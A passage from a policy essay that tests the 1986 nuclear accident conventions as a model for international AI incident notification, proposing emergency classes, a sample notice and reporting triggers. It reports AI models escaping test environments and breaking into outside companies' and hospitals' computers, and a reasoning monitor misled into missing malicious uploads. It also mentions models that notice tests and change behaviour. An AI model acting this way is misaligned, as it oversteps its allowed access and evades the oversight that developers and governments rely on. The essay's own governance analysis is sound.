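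The test predates the summer's break-ins, which would probably have led at least to an alert because they revealed a weakness that several developers shared.

### What governments owe one another

Without a treaty, an affected state would have to rely on customary international law, above all the International Court of Justice's Corfu Channel judgment about the minefield in Albanian waters. Britain had no direct proof that Albania knew about the mines. The court accepted circumstantial evidence because a state's control over its territory prevents others from collecting proof there. It concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing.

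That approach to evidence would help a country harmed by a foreign AI system, since it could not read the developer's logs. The rest of the judgment is less helpful, because Albania's duty depended on its government knowing of the danger. The judgment does not treat a company's knowledge as the state's, and a developer can know of a break-in for weeks before any official does.

The International Law Commission, which drafts legal texts for the United Nations, wrote a clearer rule in 2001. Under Article 17 of its draft articles on preventing transboundary harm, a state must notify others likely to be affected by an emergency "without delay". Governments have never turned the draft into a treaty, and it applies only to activities that risk significant harm through their "physical consequences". An AI agent that shut down ventilators in a foreign hospital would arguably qualify, but one that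 copied a foreign company's customer records probably would not.

Governments have already had much of this argument over cyberattacks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of legal experts' account of how international law applies to cyber operations, includes a duty for states to act against operations launched from their territory that seriously harm other states. The Netherlands and Finland consider this duty binding. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to make it customary law. Even for states that accept the duty, it is mainly a duty to stop the operation, and warning the victim is only one step a state might take.

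The case for a customary duty is therefore strongest when a government knows that an AI system on its territory is doing serious damage abroad. It is weak for most of the events of 2026, which did limited damage and which companies apparently knew about before any government did. Customary law also sets no deadline, as was true for Chernobyl.

The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, agreed on a channel for AI on 25 September 2026. Its value as a warning system depends on which events call for a message, which office on each side answers at night, and how quickly that office must reply. Getting a reply has been a problem before. The two countries agreed in 2008 to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries, but China declined the American defence secretary's request for a call in February 2023, after American forces had shot down a Chinese balloon.

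## Which parts of the nuclear system could be used for AI?

A warning channel between governments needs rules on which events call for a message, who answers it and how quickly. The 1986 conventions contain such rules for nuclear accidents. Several writers on AI have suggested learning from them, though most mention the treaties only briefly.

### The proposals so far

Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, comes closest to using the conventions as a model. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, an article for TIME, he argues that governments already have the legal tools for an emergency plan but need to agree how and when to use them. He lists the nuclear accident treaties, the International Health Regulations, agreements that clear the way for emergency satellite equipment, and the 24-hour contact points that police use for cybercrime. His plan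 would have agreed triggers, a severity scale, a global co-ordinator, shared incident reporting, authenticated radio messages to the public and a list of containment measures, such as switching infrastructure to manual control. He would place it within the United Nations.

Truby would also let governments act when they only suspect AI is involved, because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage. The drafters of the 1986 conventions hardly needed such a rule, since a state with a damaged reactor knows the emergency is nuclear. In his second TIME article, summarised in the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Truby asks who could legitimately negotiate for humanity with an AI that had escaped human control. The nuclear treaties do not help answer that question.

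*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, focuses more on how the treaties came about. It argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding rules on advanced AI nearly impossible for now, but that a crisis might briefly change this, so governments should prepare. According to the paper, Chernobyl pushed governments to adopt conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. This oversimplifies the history, because Soviet experts helped write the earlier guidelines, which governments left non-binding largely to save time. The paper is right that the IAEA gave governments a ready place to negotiate.

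Two broader proposals take less from the conventions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals and recommends one of its own. Developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing to train would have to pass audits, and national AI safety institutes could have development paused if they found the risk unacceptable. The paper cites the IAEA, with its inspections and safety reviews, as a precedent, but not the accident conventions. It calls incident reporting "crucial" as a way to raise awareness of risks and build support for a treaty, whereas a warning system needs reports that arrive in time to be useful.

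The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a mainly Chinese group of experts with a co-leader from Cambridge, lists both conventions, along with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as parts of a system that is "both coercive and cooperative". That description fits the weapons inspections but not the accident treaties, which give the IAEA no power to compel anyone. The emergency measures the paper proposes for AI, such as suspending hazardous research and restricting the flow of money and technology, would go much further than anything states accepted in 1986. The paper also warns, more convincingly, against simply copying existing institutions.

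An article in Just Security, an online journal on law and security, calls for AI incident notification agreements and describes them as the equivalent of nuclear hotlines. The Early Notification Convention is a better comparison because it requires states to notify others of certain nuclear accidents, whereas leaders can choose whether to use a hotline.

### A text drafted in advance

Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, in which states would settle the scope, main duties and wording before a crisis and leave some parts to be adapted to the event. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of climate-warming gases. A US-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. The 1986 conventions are a closer precedent for an emergency, because negotiators turned the IAEA's guidelines into two treaties in four weeks. The AI equivalent could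 be a short model agreement on notification that any two countries could sign now and a larger group could adopt later.

Governments that adopt a draft in a hurry also adopt its faults. The 1986 notification convention uses the phrase "radiological safety significance" to help determine which accidents must be reported. The phrase came from the 1985 guidelines and is still undefined. Chatham House would leave questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty to a later phase. That may be the only way to get a draft written, but the definition of a reportable event should not be put off.

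Drafters can find bad definitions early by testing them on real cases. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) did this with ten AI incidents in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* and concluded that legal wording often fails under time pressure. One of their examples is the European Union's category for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which an official could hardly apply in the first hours of an incident. They recommend agreeing beforehand on measurable substitutes for such terms. If the IAEA's experts had tested their phrase on a few imaginary accidents in 1984, they would probably have noticed that two governments could read it in opposite ways.

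### A contact point staffed day and night

In 1986, Sweden's automatic radiation readings from the Chernobyl accident went unread until Monday, which showed that warnings need someone on duty to read them. Article 7 of the Early Notification Convention therefore requires each state to name an office that is always available. Truby proposes that every country do the same for AI.

Many countries have a computer emergency team that deals with cyberattacks. It would be more sensible to put a round-the-clock desk for AI emergencies there, with AI specialists on call, than in the national AI safety institutes, which mainly do research and testing and don't exist in most countries. The institutes are the obvious alternative because they already work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before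 taking action*. A proposal in Just Security would turn them, with China added, into a rapid response network that had to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crossed a border.

The serious objection to using a contact point for AI is speed. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an industrial accident unfolds over hours or days, while an AI malfunction could spread through connected networks in minutes, too fast for a duty officer with a telephone to stop. Chatham House proposes building shutdown mechanisms into the systems themselves. The contact point would be for the slower work that follows, such as finding out which computers a model entered and cancelling the passwords it took. In the 2026 break-ins this work took days or weeks, and an answer within the hour would have been quick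 enough in every case that companies have described.

### A short first notice, then updates

The convention separates a brief first message from the full report. In 2011, Japan's regulator left Fukushima Daiichi out of its first standard message and added it an hour later. This omission did far less harm than waiting months for a complete account would have.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that AI developers notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident. The proposal is based on American domestic law on nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no threat to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an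 incident. If the case relied on the model being unable to help a non-expert break into a computer, the developer would have to report any instance of such help, even if nobody was hurt. The definition would therefore cover near misses, which the convention does not. Developers would notify only the national agency, so an international agreement would have to require the agency to pass on a short version of the notice.

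Early notices about AI will sometimes be wrong, perhaps more often than early notices about reactors. An apparent runaway model may be an ordinary criminal using one, and a government that blamed a foreign company too soon could start a diplomatic quarrel. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, another essay on the forum, suggests that governments confer through a pre-arranged technical channel before anyone attributes the incident in public. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice applies a similar principle to companies and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. A treaty could extend that principle to governments in one sentence.

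### Agreed emergency classes

A nuclear power plant declares one of four emergency classes, from an alert to a general emergency, based on conditions there. The IAEA's emergency centre can act on that declaration without judging whether a release is "likely".

Several scales exist for ranking AI incidents by severity, much as INES does for nuclear events. A Chinese standards committee issued guidelines in September 2025 that sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, according to Zhang and colleagues. Gomez and colleagues describe a scale from The Future Society, a policy organisation, that runs from a contained "incident" through an "emergency" to a "crisis" with large-scale harm. Zhang and colleagues also describe a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous abilities. This framework can be used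 to identify models that need more care, but not to alert foreign governments soon after something goes wrong.

A counterpart to the nuclear classes would describe the situation as the developer can observe it. It might look like this:

| Class | What the developer observes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | A model has broken its limits on the developer's own systems | The developer tells its own government |
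| External | A model has entered computers that belong to others, and the developer has stopped it | The government sends a notice to the countries concerned |
| Uncontrolled | The developer cannot stop a model, or cannot account for every copy of its weights | The government sends a notice to all parties |

Reactor classes rest on decades of analysis. Engineers know roughly how long a core lasts without cooling, so they can predict what follows when the pumps lose power. No reading from an AI model has that predictive value, but the classes above do not require a forecast. They depend on facts that a company can establish from its logs, and Anthropic would have been in the second class on the day it found its first three break-ins. Developers would have to search their records regularly, because a model that nobody had noticed would have no class.

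### Regular exercises

Test messages are a way to check whether the arrangements in a treaty exist in practice. In 2024, more than half of the nuclear contact points did not confirm that they had received their test message. In its report on an Athens roundtable about AI incidents, The Future Society (2026) headed one finding "Response capacity exists on paper only".

Truby wants countries to rehearse waves of disinformation, model failures and outages that affect several sectors at once. Chatham House recommends scenario exercises for senior officials, including practice in explaining a crisis to the public. Nuclear planners can base their exercises on Chernobyl and Fukushima, but nobody has seen an AI emergency, so AI exercises may prepare officials for the wrong event.

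The simplest exercise is to send a message at three in the morning and count the replies, which avoids this problem because it needs no scenario. A second exercise could replay one of the 2026 break-ins, giving officials the facts in the order the company learned them. Publishing the overall reply rate for nuclear exercises has not improved it, so an AI network could try publishing results country by country.

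### Terms for help, settled beforehand

Foreign experts who arrive during an emergency need to know who commands them, who pays and who is liable if they do damage. The Assistance Convention has rules for all three, although about a quarter of its parties have rejected or limited its protections for helpers.

The same questions would arise if a hospital network in one country needed engineers from an AI company in another. Someone would have to decide whether the engineers could read patient records, whether they could take a ward's computers offline, and who would compensate the hospital if they took the wrong ones offline. Lawyers could write standard terms on these points before an emergency. The terms would need an extra clause on the developer's secrets, because the hospital's own experts would want to see the model's logs.

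Chatham House proposes rapid-response teams drawn from the safety institutes of allied countries, which already trust one another. That is probably the quickest way to start. But the Assistance Convention has been most useful to countries such as Georgia and Chile, which had few specialists of their own. Truby prefers the United Nations partly because he wants help to reach countries without advanced AI capacity. Standard terms that any country could sign would let the allied teams work in countries outside the alliance.

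The main objection is that most of the expertise belongs to private companies, and a treaty between states cannot commit them. The nuclear network has a partial solution, in that the United Arab Emirates registered the company that runs its power plant among its helpers. A state could register an AI developer in the same way if the developer agreed. Other governments would then at least know whom to call, though registration would not oblige the company to help.

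### A first notice, written out

Suppose a company in Country A finds that one of its models left a test environment and entered the computers of a hospital group in Country B. The convention asks for only four things in the first message: the fact of the accident, its nature, the time and, where appropriate, the place. An AI version could read:

> Country A informs Country B that an AI model run by a company in Country A has entered computers in Country B without permission. The model first entered at about 03:20 UTC on 11 May, and the company discovered this at 14:10 UTC on 12 May. The model ran in a data centre in Country A. The computers belong to a hospital group in Country B, which the company has telephoned. The company shut the model down at 14:25 UTC on 12 May but does not yet know whether the model left any software running. The incident is classed as External. Country A will send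 its next message by 18:00 UTC on 12 May. The duty officer's number is below.

The original four items fit easily. The notice adds the model's current state, which a recipient would want to know first, and the time of the next message, so that anyone who had heard nothing by 18:00 would have reason to call.

The fuller report is harder to adapt. The table goes through the contents that Article 5 requires.

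| Item in the convention | AI version | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Time and nature of the accident | The same, with separate times for the start and the discovery | Carries over |
| Known or assumed cause | For example, a test environment that somebody had connected to the internet by mistake | Carries over |
| Protective measures outside the plant | Passwords cancelled, network addresses blocked, owners warned | Carries over |
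| Exact location | Where the model ran, and which computers it entered | Needs changing |
| Facility or activity | The developer, the model and its version, its task, and who was running it | Needs changing |
| Quantity and composition of the release | Number of computers entered, data and passwords taken, software left behind | Needs changing |
| Radiation measurements | Logs of the model's actions | Needs changing |
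| Expected development and forecast of the release | Whether the model or a copy is still running, and what it was trying to do | Needs changing |
| Effective height of the release | None | No equivalent |
| Weather and water conditions | None | No equivalent |

The composition of the release is the most valuable item in both the nuclear and AI reports, because it determines which protection works. A hospital can cancel a stolen password and remove malicious software, but it cannot call back patient records that a model has copied elsewhere. The AI report should include details that hospital staff can search for, such as the names of files the model created and the addresses it connected from.

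The lack of an equivalent to weather data is a larger gap. A government can forecast the path of a plume, but nobody has a comparable map of the trusted connections between computers in different countries. The best substitute is the hospital group's list of its own connections, which Country A does not have. Country B would have to send information back, which the 1986 convention does not require. The European rule of 1987 is a better model because it requires countries that receive a warning to report their own measures and readings.

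The convention also calls for updates until the emergency ends. Unlike iodine-131, which decays by itself, a stolen password works until somebody changes it. Only Country B can say when the hospital has finished changing its stolen passwords, so Country B should close the case.

### Harm abroad or emergency measures at home

The sample notice is written as if Country A has already decided to send it. Two nuclear rules could be used to make that decision. Under the Early Notification Convention, the trigger is possible harm to health abroad. Under the European rule, it is widespread measures to protect a state's own public. The table applies each rule to events from earlier sections, including some that happened before the rule existed or outside its reach.

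| Event | Possible harm abroad | The state's own measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | A duty from the first hours, but Soviet leaders were told that the reactor was undamaged | A duty once the government decided to evacuate Pripyat |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Disputable, and Japan treated its reports as voluntary | A duty once Japan ordered people to leave |
| Meltdown inside an intact containment, with villages evacuated | Probably no duty | A duty, unless the government argued that a significant release was unlikely |
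| Ruthenium cloud, 2017 | Probably no duty | No duty, since no known measures were taken |
| AI break-ins, 2026 | Probably no duty, since the known damage was small | No duty, since no government is known to have taken protective measures |

The nuclear record favours requiring a state to report an accident when it takes protective measures, rather than when it expects harm abroad. Fukushima is the strongest evidence, because Japan had three reactors in meltdown and could still classify its reports as voluntary under a rule based on expected harm abroad. Outsiders cannot see an official's estimate of that harm, but nobody could have overlooked the evacuation orders. For AI, the visible measures might include a government ordering a company to withdraw a model, or telling power stations and hospitals to disconnect from a service.

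The rule needs one large change, a different trigger, before it would work for AI. After a reactor accident, the people in most danger usually live near the plant, so their own government has to act first. An AI model can do all its damage in another country while nobody at home needs protection, and the last row of the table shows the result. The measures taken in 2026 were the developers' own, such as Anthropic's halt to its cyber tests. If the duty had begun once a company had stopped a model or a test and knew that outsiders were affected, it would have applied to Anthropic from 24 July, three days before the company contacted the victims.

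A company could avoid that duty by not stopping. A minister deciding on an evacuation has voters living beside the reactor, but a developer whose model is causing trouble abroad faces less pressure to act. The duty should therefore also apply whenever a developer knows that its model has entered computers in another country, whatever the damage. This is the "external" class in the table of emergency classes, and it depends on a fact rather than a judgement about significance. It would produce many minor notices, but these could have their own keyword, as in the European system since the Krško alert.

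## Where does the comparison with nuclear accidents fail?

Country A could send its sample notice only because the company had noticed the break-in, knew that its own model was responsible and was free to say so. The operator of a damaged reactor nearly always meets these conditions, but an AI developer may not. Most published criticism of using nuclear governance as a model for AI concerns the IAEA's weapons inspections, so much of it does not apply to an accident treaty.

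### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman and the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, among others, proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023) argued against the idea for Chatham House in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*. They pointed out that a nuclear weapon needs special materials such as plutonium. Inspectors can detect tiny traces of these materials, and a country that cannot get them cannot build the weapon. AI is mostly software with uses throughout society, and open publication makes it even harder to contain. They also saw no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons do. They preferred staged approval of AI products, like that of the American drug regulator, and an international scientific body like the UN's climate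 panel.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends the proposal. He grants that a finished model is intangible but argues that training one takes physical resources. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training runs could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Under his plan, an agency could audit the data centres, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. He expects tests by government institutes to supply the missing evidence about risk. He acknowledges that the plan assumes AI will keep improving mainly through more computing power.

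This dispute is about how to supervise the development of dangerous AI. Belfield's audits might uncover an undeclared training run, but they would not show that a finished model had entered a hospital's computers. An accident treaty is not meant to stop anyone from obtaining AI, so it would not fail if AI proved impossible to contain.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues against copying nuclear inspections for AI. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the engineers they inspect. A test of an AI model can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that the model lacks one, and some models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

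Hatz is more favourable to nuclear comparisons in general, because many of their uses do not require AI to resemble nuclear technology. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, draw warnings from failures such as the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, and cite that plan to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously. Copying a treaty's clauses requires a closer resemblance, because a clause works only if the circumstances it relies on also exist for AI.

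The table sorts the main criticisms, including several that Hatz collects, by how much they matter to each kind of treaty.

| Criticism | Against inspections | Against accident notification |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves no physical traces | Strong, though large data centres are visible | Strong, because other countries may never learn of an accident |
| Tests cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Strong | Weak for a first notice, which reports something that has happened |
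| Governments disagree about catastrophic risk | Strong | Weak, because they can agree to report break-ins without agreeing on the worst case |
| Nobody can recall a published model | Strong | Moderate, because the source of an accident may be unknown |
| The IAEA struggles to enforce its rules | Strong, though Belfield thinks its record is good | Weak, because the accident conventions never gave it enforcement powers |
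| Private companies do most of the work | Moderate | Strong, because a company may know of an accident long before its government |

### Would anyone abroad notice?

A government that hides a nuclear accident risks exposure because air filters in other countries can detect the radioactive material released. In 2017, European laboratories traced a cloud of radioactive ruthenium to the southern Urals without Russia's help. An AI system that goes wrong inside a company releases nothing comparable, so its developer and government can keep quiet with much less risk of exposure. A treaty on AI emergencies that depends on honest reports would therefore lack one of the main incentives for honesty.

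The break-ins of 2026 partly bear this out, since the first two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

The best counterexample is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models between 9 and 13 July. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and the AI agents behind the attack then collected passwords and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to separate real warnings from noise, detected the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

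A victim's computers can therefore provide some of the warning that Sweden's air filters gave in 1986, but they reveal less about the source. Swedish scientists traced the fallout to a Soviet reactor within hours. Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone could download. *Unprecedented* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role only the following week. Hugging Face is also an AI company with unusually good defences. A small hospital would more likely resemble the victims in the Anthropic case.

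Some AI failures leave no evidence for outsiders to find. If a model misleads its testers, or staff stop it just before it escapes, the accident resembles a meltdown inside an intact containment. Even the developer's own monitors can miss such events. Unlike a Geiger counter, whose reading doesn't depend on what the plant's staff believe, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic tested such monitors and found that they would have missed the case in which Claude uploaded malicious software to a public repository, because Claude's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

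The 1986 notification convention gives countries no right to ask about a suspected accident. Including one in an AI treaty would reduce this problem. A country that found an intruder of unknown origin could send the technical details to every party, and each party would have its developers search their records. The IAEA made a similar request to its European members about the ruthenium. A false denial would be as hard to disprove as Russia's was, but OpenAI's case shows that a search by the right company can settle the matter within days.

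### Which state is responsible?

The 1986 notification convention can assign a state the duty to report because nuclear accidents usually start at a known location. Reactors and fuel plants are few, licensed and fixed in place, and a nuclear-powered satellite has a launching state.

AI models can run anywhere with suitable computers, and some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run compressed versions on ordinary computers that no provider monitors. Gomes also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes.

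Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model. Someone in Brazil removes its safeguards and runs it on a rented server in Ireland, and it enters a hospital's computers in Kenya. The rule for reactors would require Ireland to notify Kenya because the activity took place in Ireland, but the Irish government would know nothing about it. The rule for satellites would place the duty on China, although the developer gave up control of the model by publishing it. Neither rule would place a duty on Brazil, where the person responsible lives.

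The reactor rule can work here because the Irish hosting company has the customer's account details and network records, which Kenya would need to trace the attack. The rule fails if the person runs the model on a computer at home.

Belfield replies more broadly that only five to ten companies can build the most capable models. The goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. If only the most capable models can cause an emergency, a few governments could supervise nearly every possible source. But Belfield wrote this in September 2024, four months before the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that it said rivalled the leading closed ones at a fraction of the cost. Even if the few leading companies are the first to develop a dangerous ability, others may have it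 some months later.

So far the problem lies mostly in the future. All the break-ins described earlier involved closed models run by their developers or official testers, and the records identified the model once somebody searched them. For an accident with a published model, the Assistance Convention is the more useful precedent, because a state can ask for help wherever the accident began. In 2002, Georgia got help with radioactive sources left behind by the Soviet Union, which no longer existed.

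### What would a report give away?

The 1986 convention's exemption for nuclear weapons matters little for power reactors, because reactors are separate from warheads and are on the convention's list of covered facilities. With AI, the same model may draft a hospital's letters and help plan a military operation. If governments could claim a military exemption for any model their armed forces also used, it might cover much of the work of the leading developers. Diplomats already tend to handle military AI separately. According to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, they have increasingly discussed it since 2023, notably at the United Nations and at a series of summits on its responsible use.

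Careful drafting could keep a military exemption narrow, as it apparently did for submarine reactors in 1986. An AI treaty could exempt uses such as operations under military command and still cover a company's tests of a model it also sells to an army. But a state whose secret system accidentally entered a neighbour's power grid would probably not report it, whatever the treaty required.

Civilian developers also have secrets to protect. When a power station reports a release of iodine, its competitors learn little, because it is widely known how reactors work. Competitors learned more from OpenAI's statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), which disclosed that the company had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that developers have commercial reasons to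 withhold what their systems can do and security reasons not to disclose weaknesses. The security reasons are sound, because the same flaw may exist in many other companies' systems, and a public description would help attackers until the software's maker had fixed it.

OpenAI dealt with this by publishing in stages. In its first statement, it said the flaw was in another company's software and that it had already informed that company. It named the product, Artifactory, a week later. Anthropic published one record of a break-in with light redactions and at first withheld the others to protect the victims. Governments could likewise send the basic facts at once and the method only after the flaw has been fixed.

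Wilkinson and colleagues also argue that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. This is a serious obstacle to inspections but hardly affects notification, because a notice does not have to include the weights.

### Could governments agree on how bad it is?

Radiation specialists share standard units, the becquerel and the sievert, and the IAEA can combine readings from about fifty countries in one database. People who record AI incidents do not agree on what to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several definitions. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while AIAAIC counts an event only if it becomes public, so Anthropic's January break-in did not meet its definition until September, when it became public.

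The severity of an AI incident is harder to measure than that of a nuclear accident. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology tracker that gives each incident 30 scores from 0 to 5, covering the direct, indirect and inferred effects of ten kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a single five-level scale. Its top level includes more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion or more, and a total surveillance state. The sievert can combine different kinds of radiation because they do similar damage to the body, but no unit could convert lost privacy into deaths in that way. The closest thing to a shared format is the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which has 29 criteria and lets countries adapt their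 responses to their own laws.

AI also lacks a technical agency with the IAEA's standing. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for its first two years, which is less than the major companies spend in a week. They add that regulators mostly rely on what developers choose to tell them.

These are weaknesses, but the nuclear treaties began with some of them. The notification convention was in force for more than three years before the International Nuclear Event Scale existed, and its threshold for notification is still undefined. Countries used the same units for radioactivity in 1986, but their limits for milk differed a hundredfold. During the Fukushima accident in 2011, the IAEA also depended on one government for nearly all its data.

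A trigger based on a plain fact, such as a model entering computers abroad, needs no severity scale. American nuclear rules already work this way. Ortega describes a Connecticut plant whose operator had to notify the regulator in 2024 because the secondary containment, an outer barrier against leaks, had not worked for eight hours. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests that a release was close.

The lack of measurement is a bigger problem at the end of an emergency. Instruments can confirm that a reactor has stopped releasing radioactive material. A government closing an AI case has to say, without such a measurement, that no copy of the model is still running and that the model left no software behind. Rost similarly argues that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Anthropic's first search of its records missed a break-in. A closing notice should therefore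 list what the company searched and how, so that recipients can judge what it might have missed.

### Who could help?

Many countries can help one that has lost a caesium source, because the instruments and treatments are standard. If a developer cannot control its model, outside helpers may need the model's weights, its logs and engineers who know how such systems are trained. Most of the engineers who could use that material work for the developer's competitors, so both sides are reluctant to cooperate. The nuclear field has had the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Hatz cites a study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that more complex technologies required more trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

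Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack code and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers, so the stolen credentials in the logs were not sent to an outside provider. Open publication of model weights makes attackers harder to trace, but in this case it also gave the victim a tool it could use immediately.

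A victim can do most of the recovery work without seeing the model that attacked it, so help from the developer's rivals is less necessary than it sounds. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and hired forensic specialists. OpenAI, the developer, brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, none of which sells a competing model. Anthropic gave METR access to its records under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks, and allowed its employees to share confidential information. Developers will evidently open their records to outsiders who are not competitors and have agreed terms.

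However, those reviews started after the models had stopped, and eight weeks is too long in an emergency. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that lets security teams use its models for defence. It would help if national emergency teams joined such programmes now, so that filters would not block them on the first night of an emergency.

A developer that could not stop its own model would probably need help from a rival's engineers. Developers could sign contracts with one another in advance, using the Assistance Convention's confidentiality terms, and their governments could require these contracts before registering developers as helpers.
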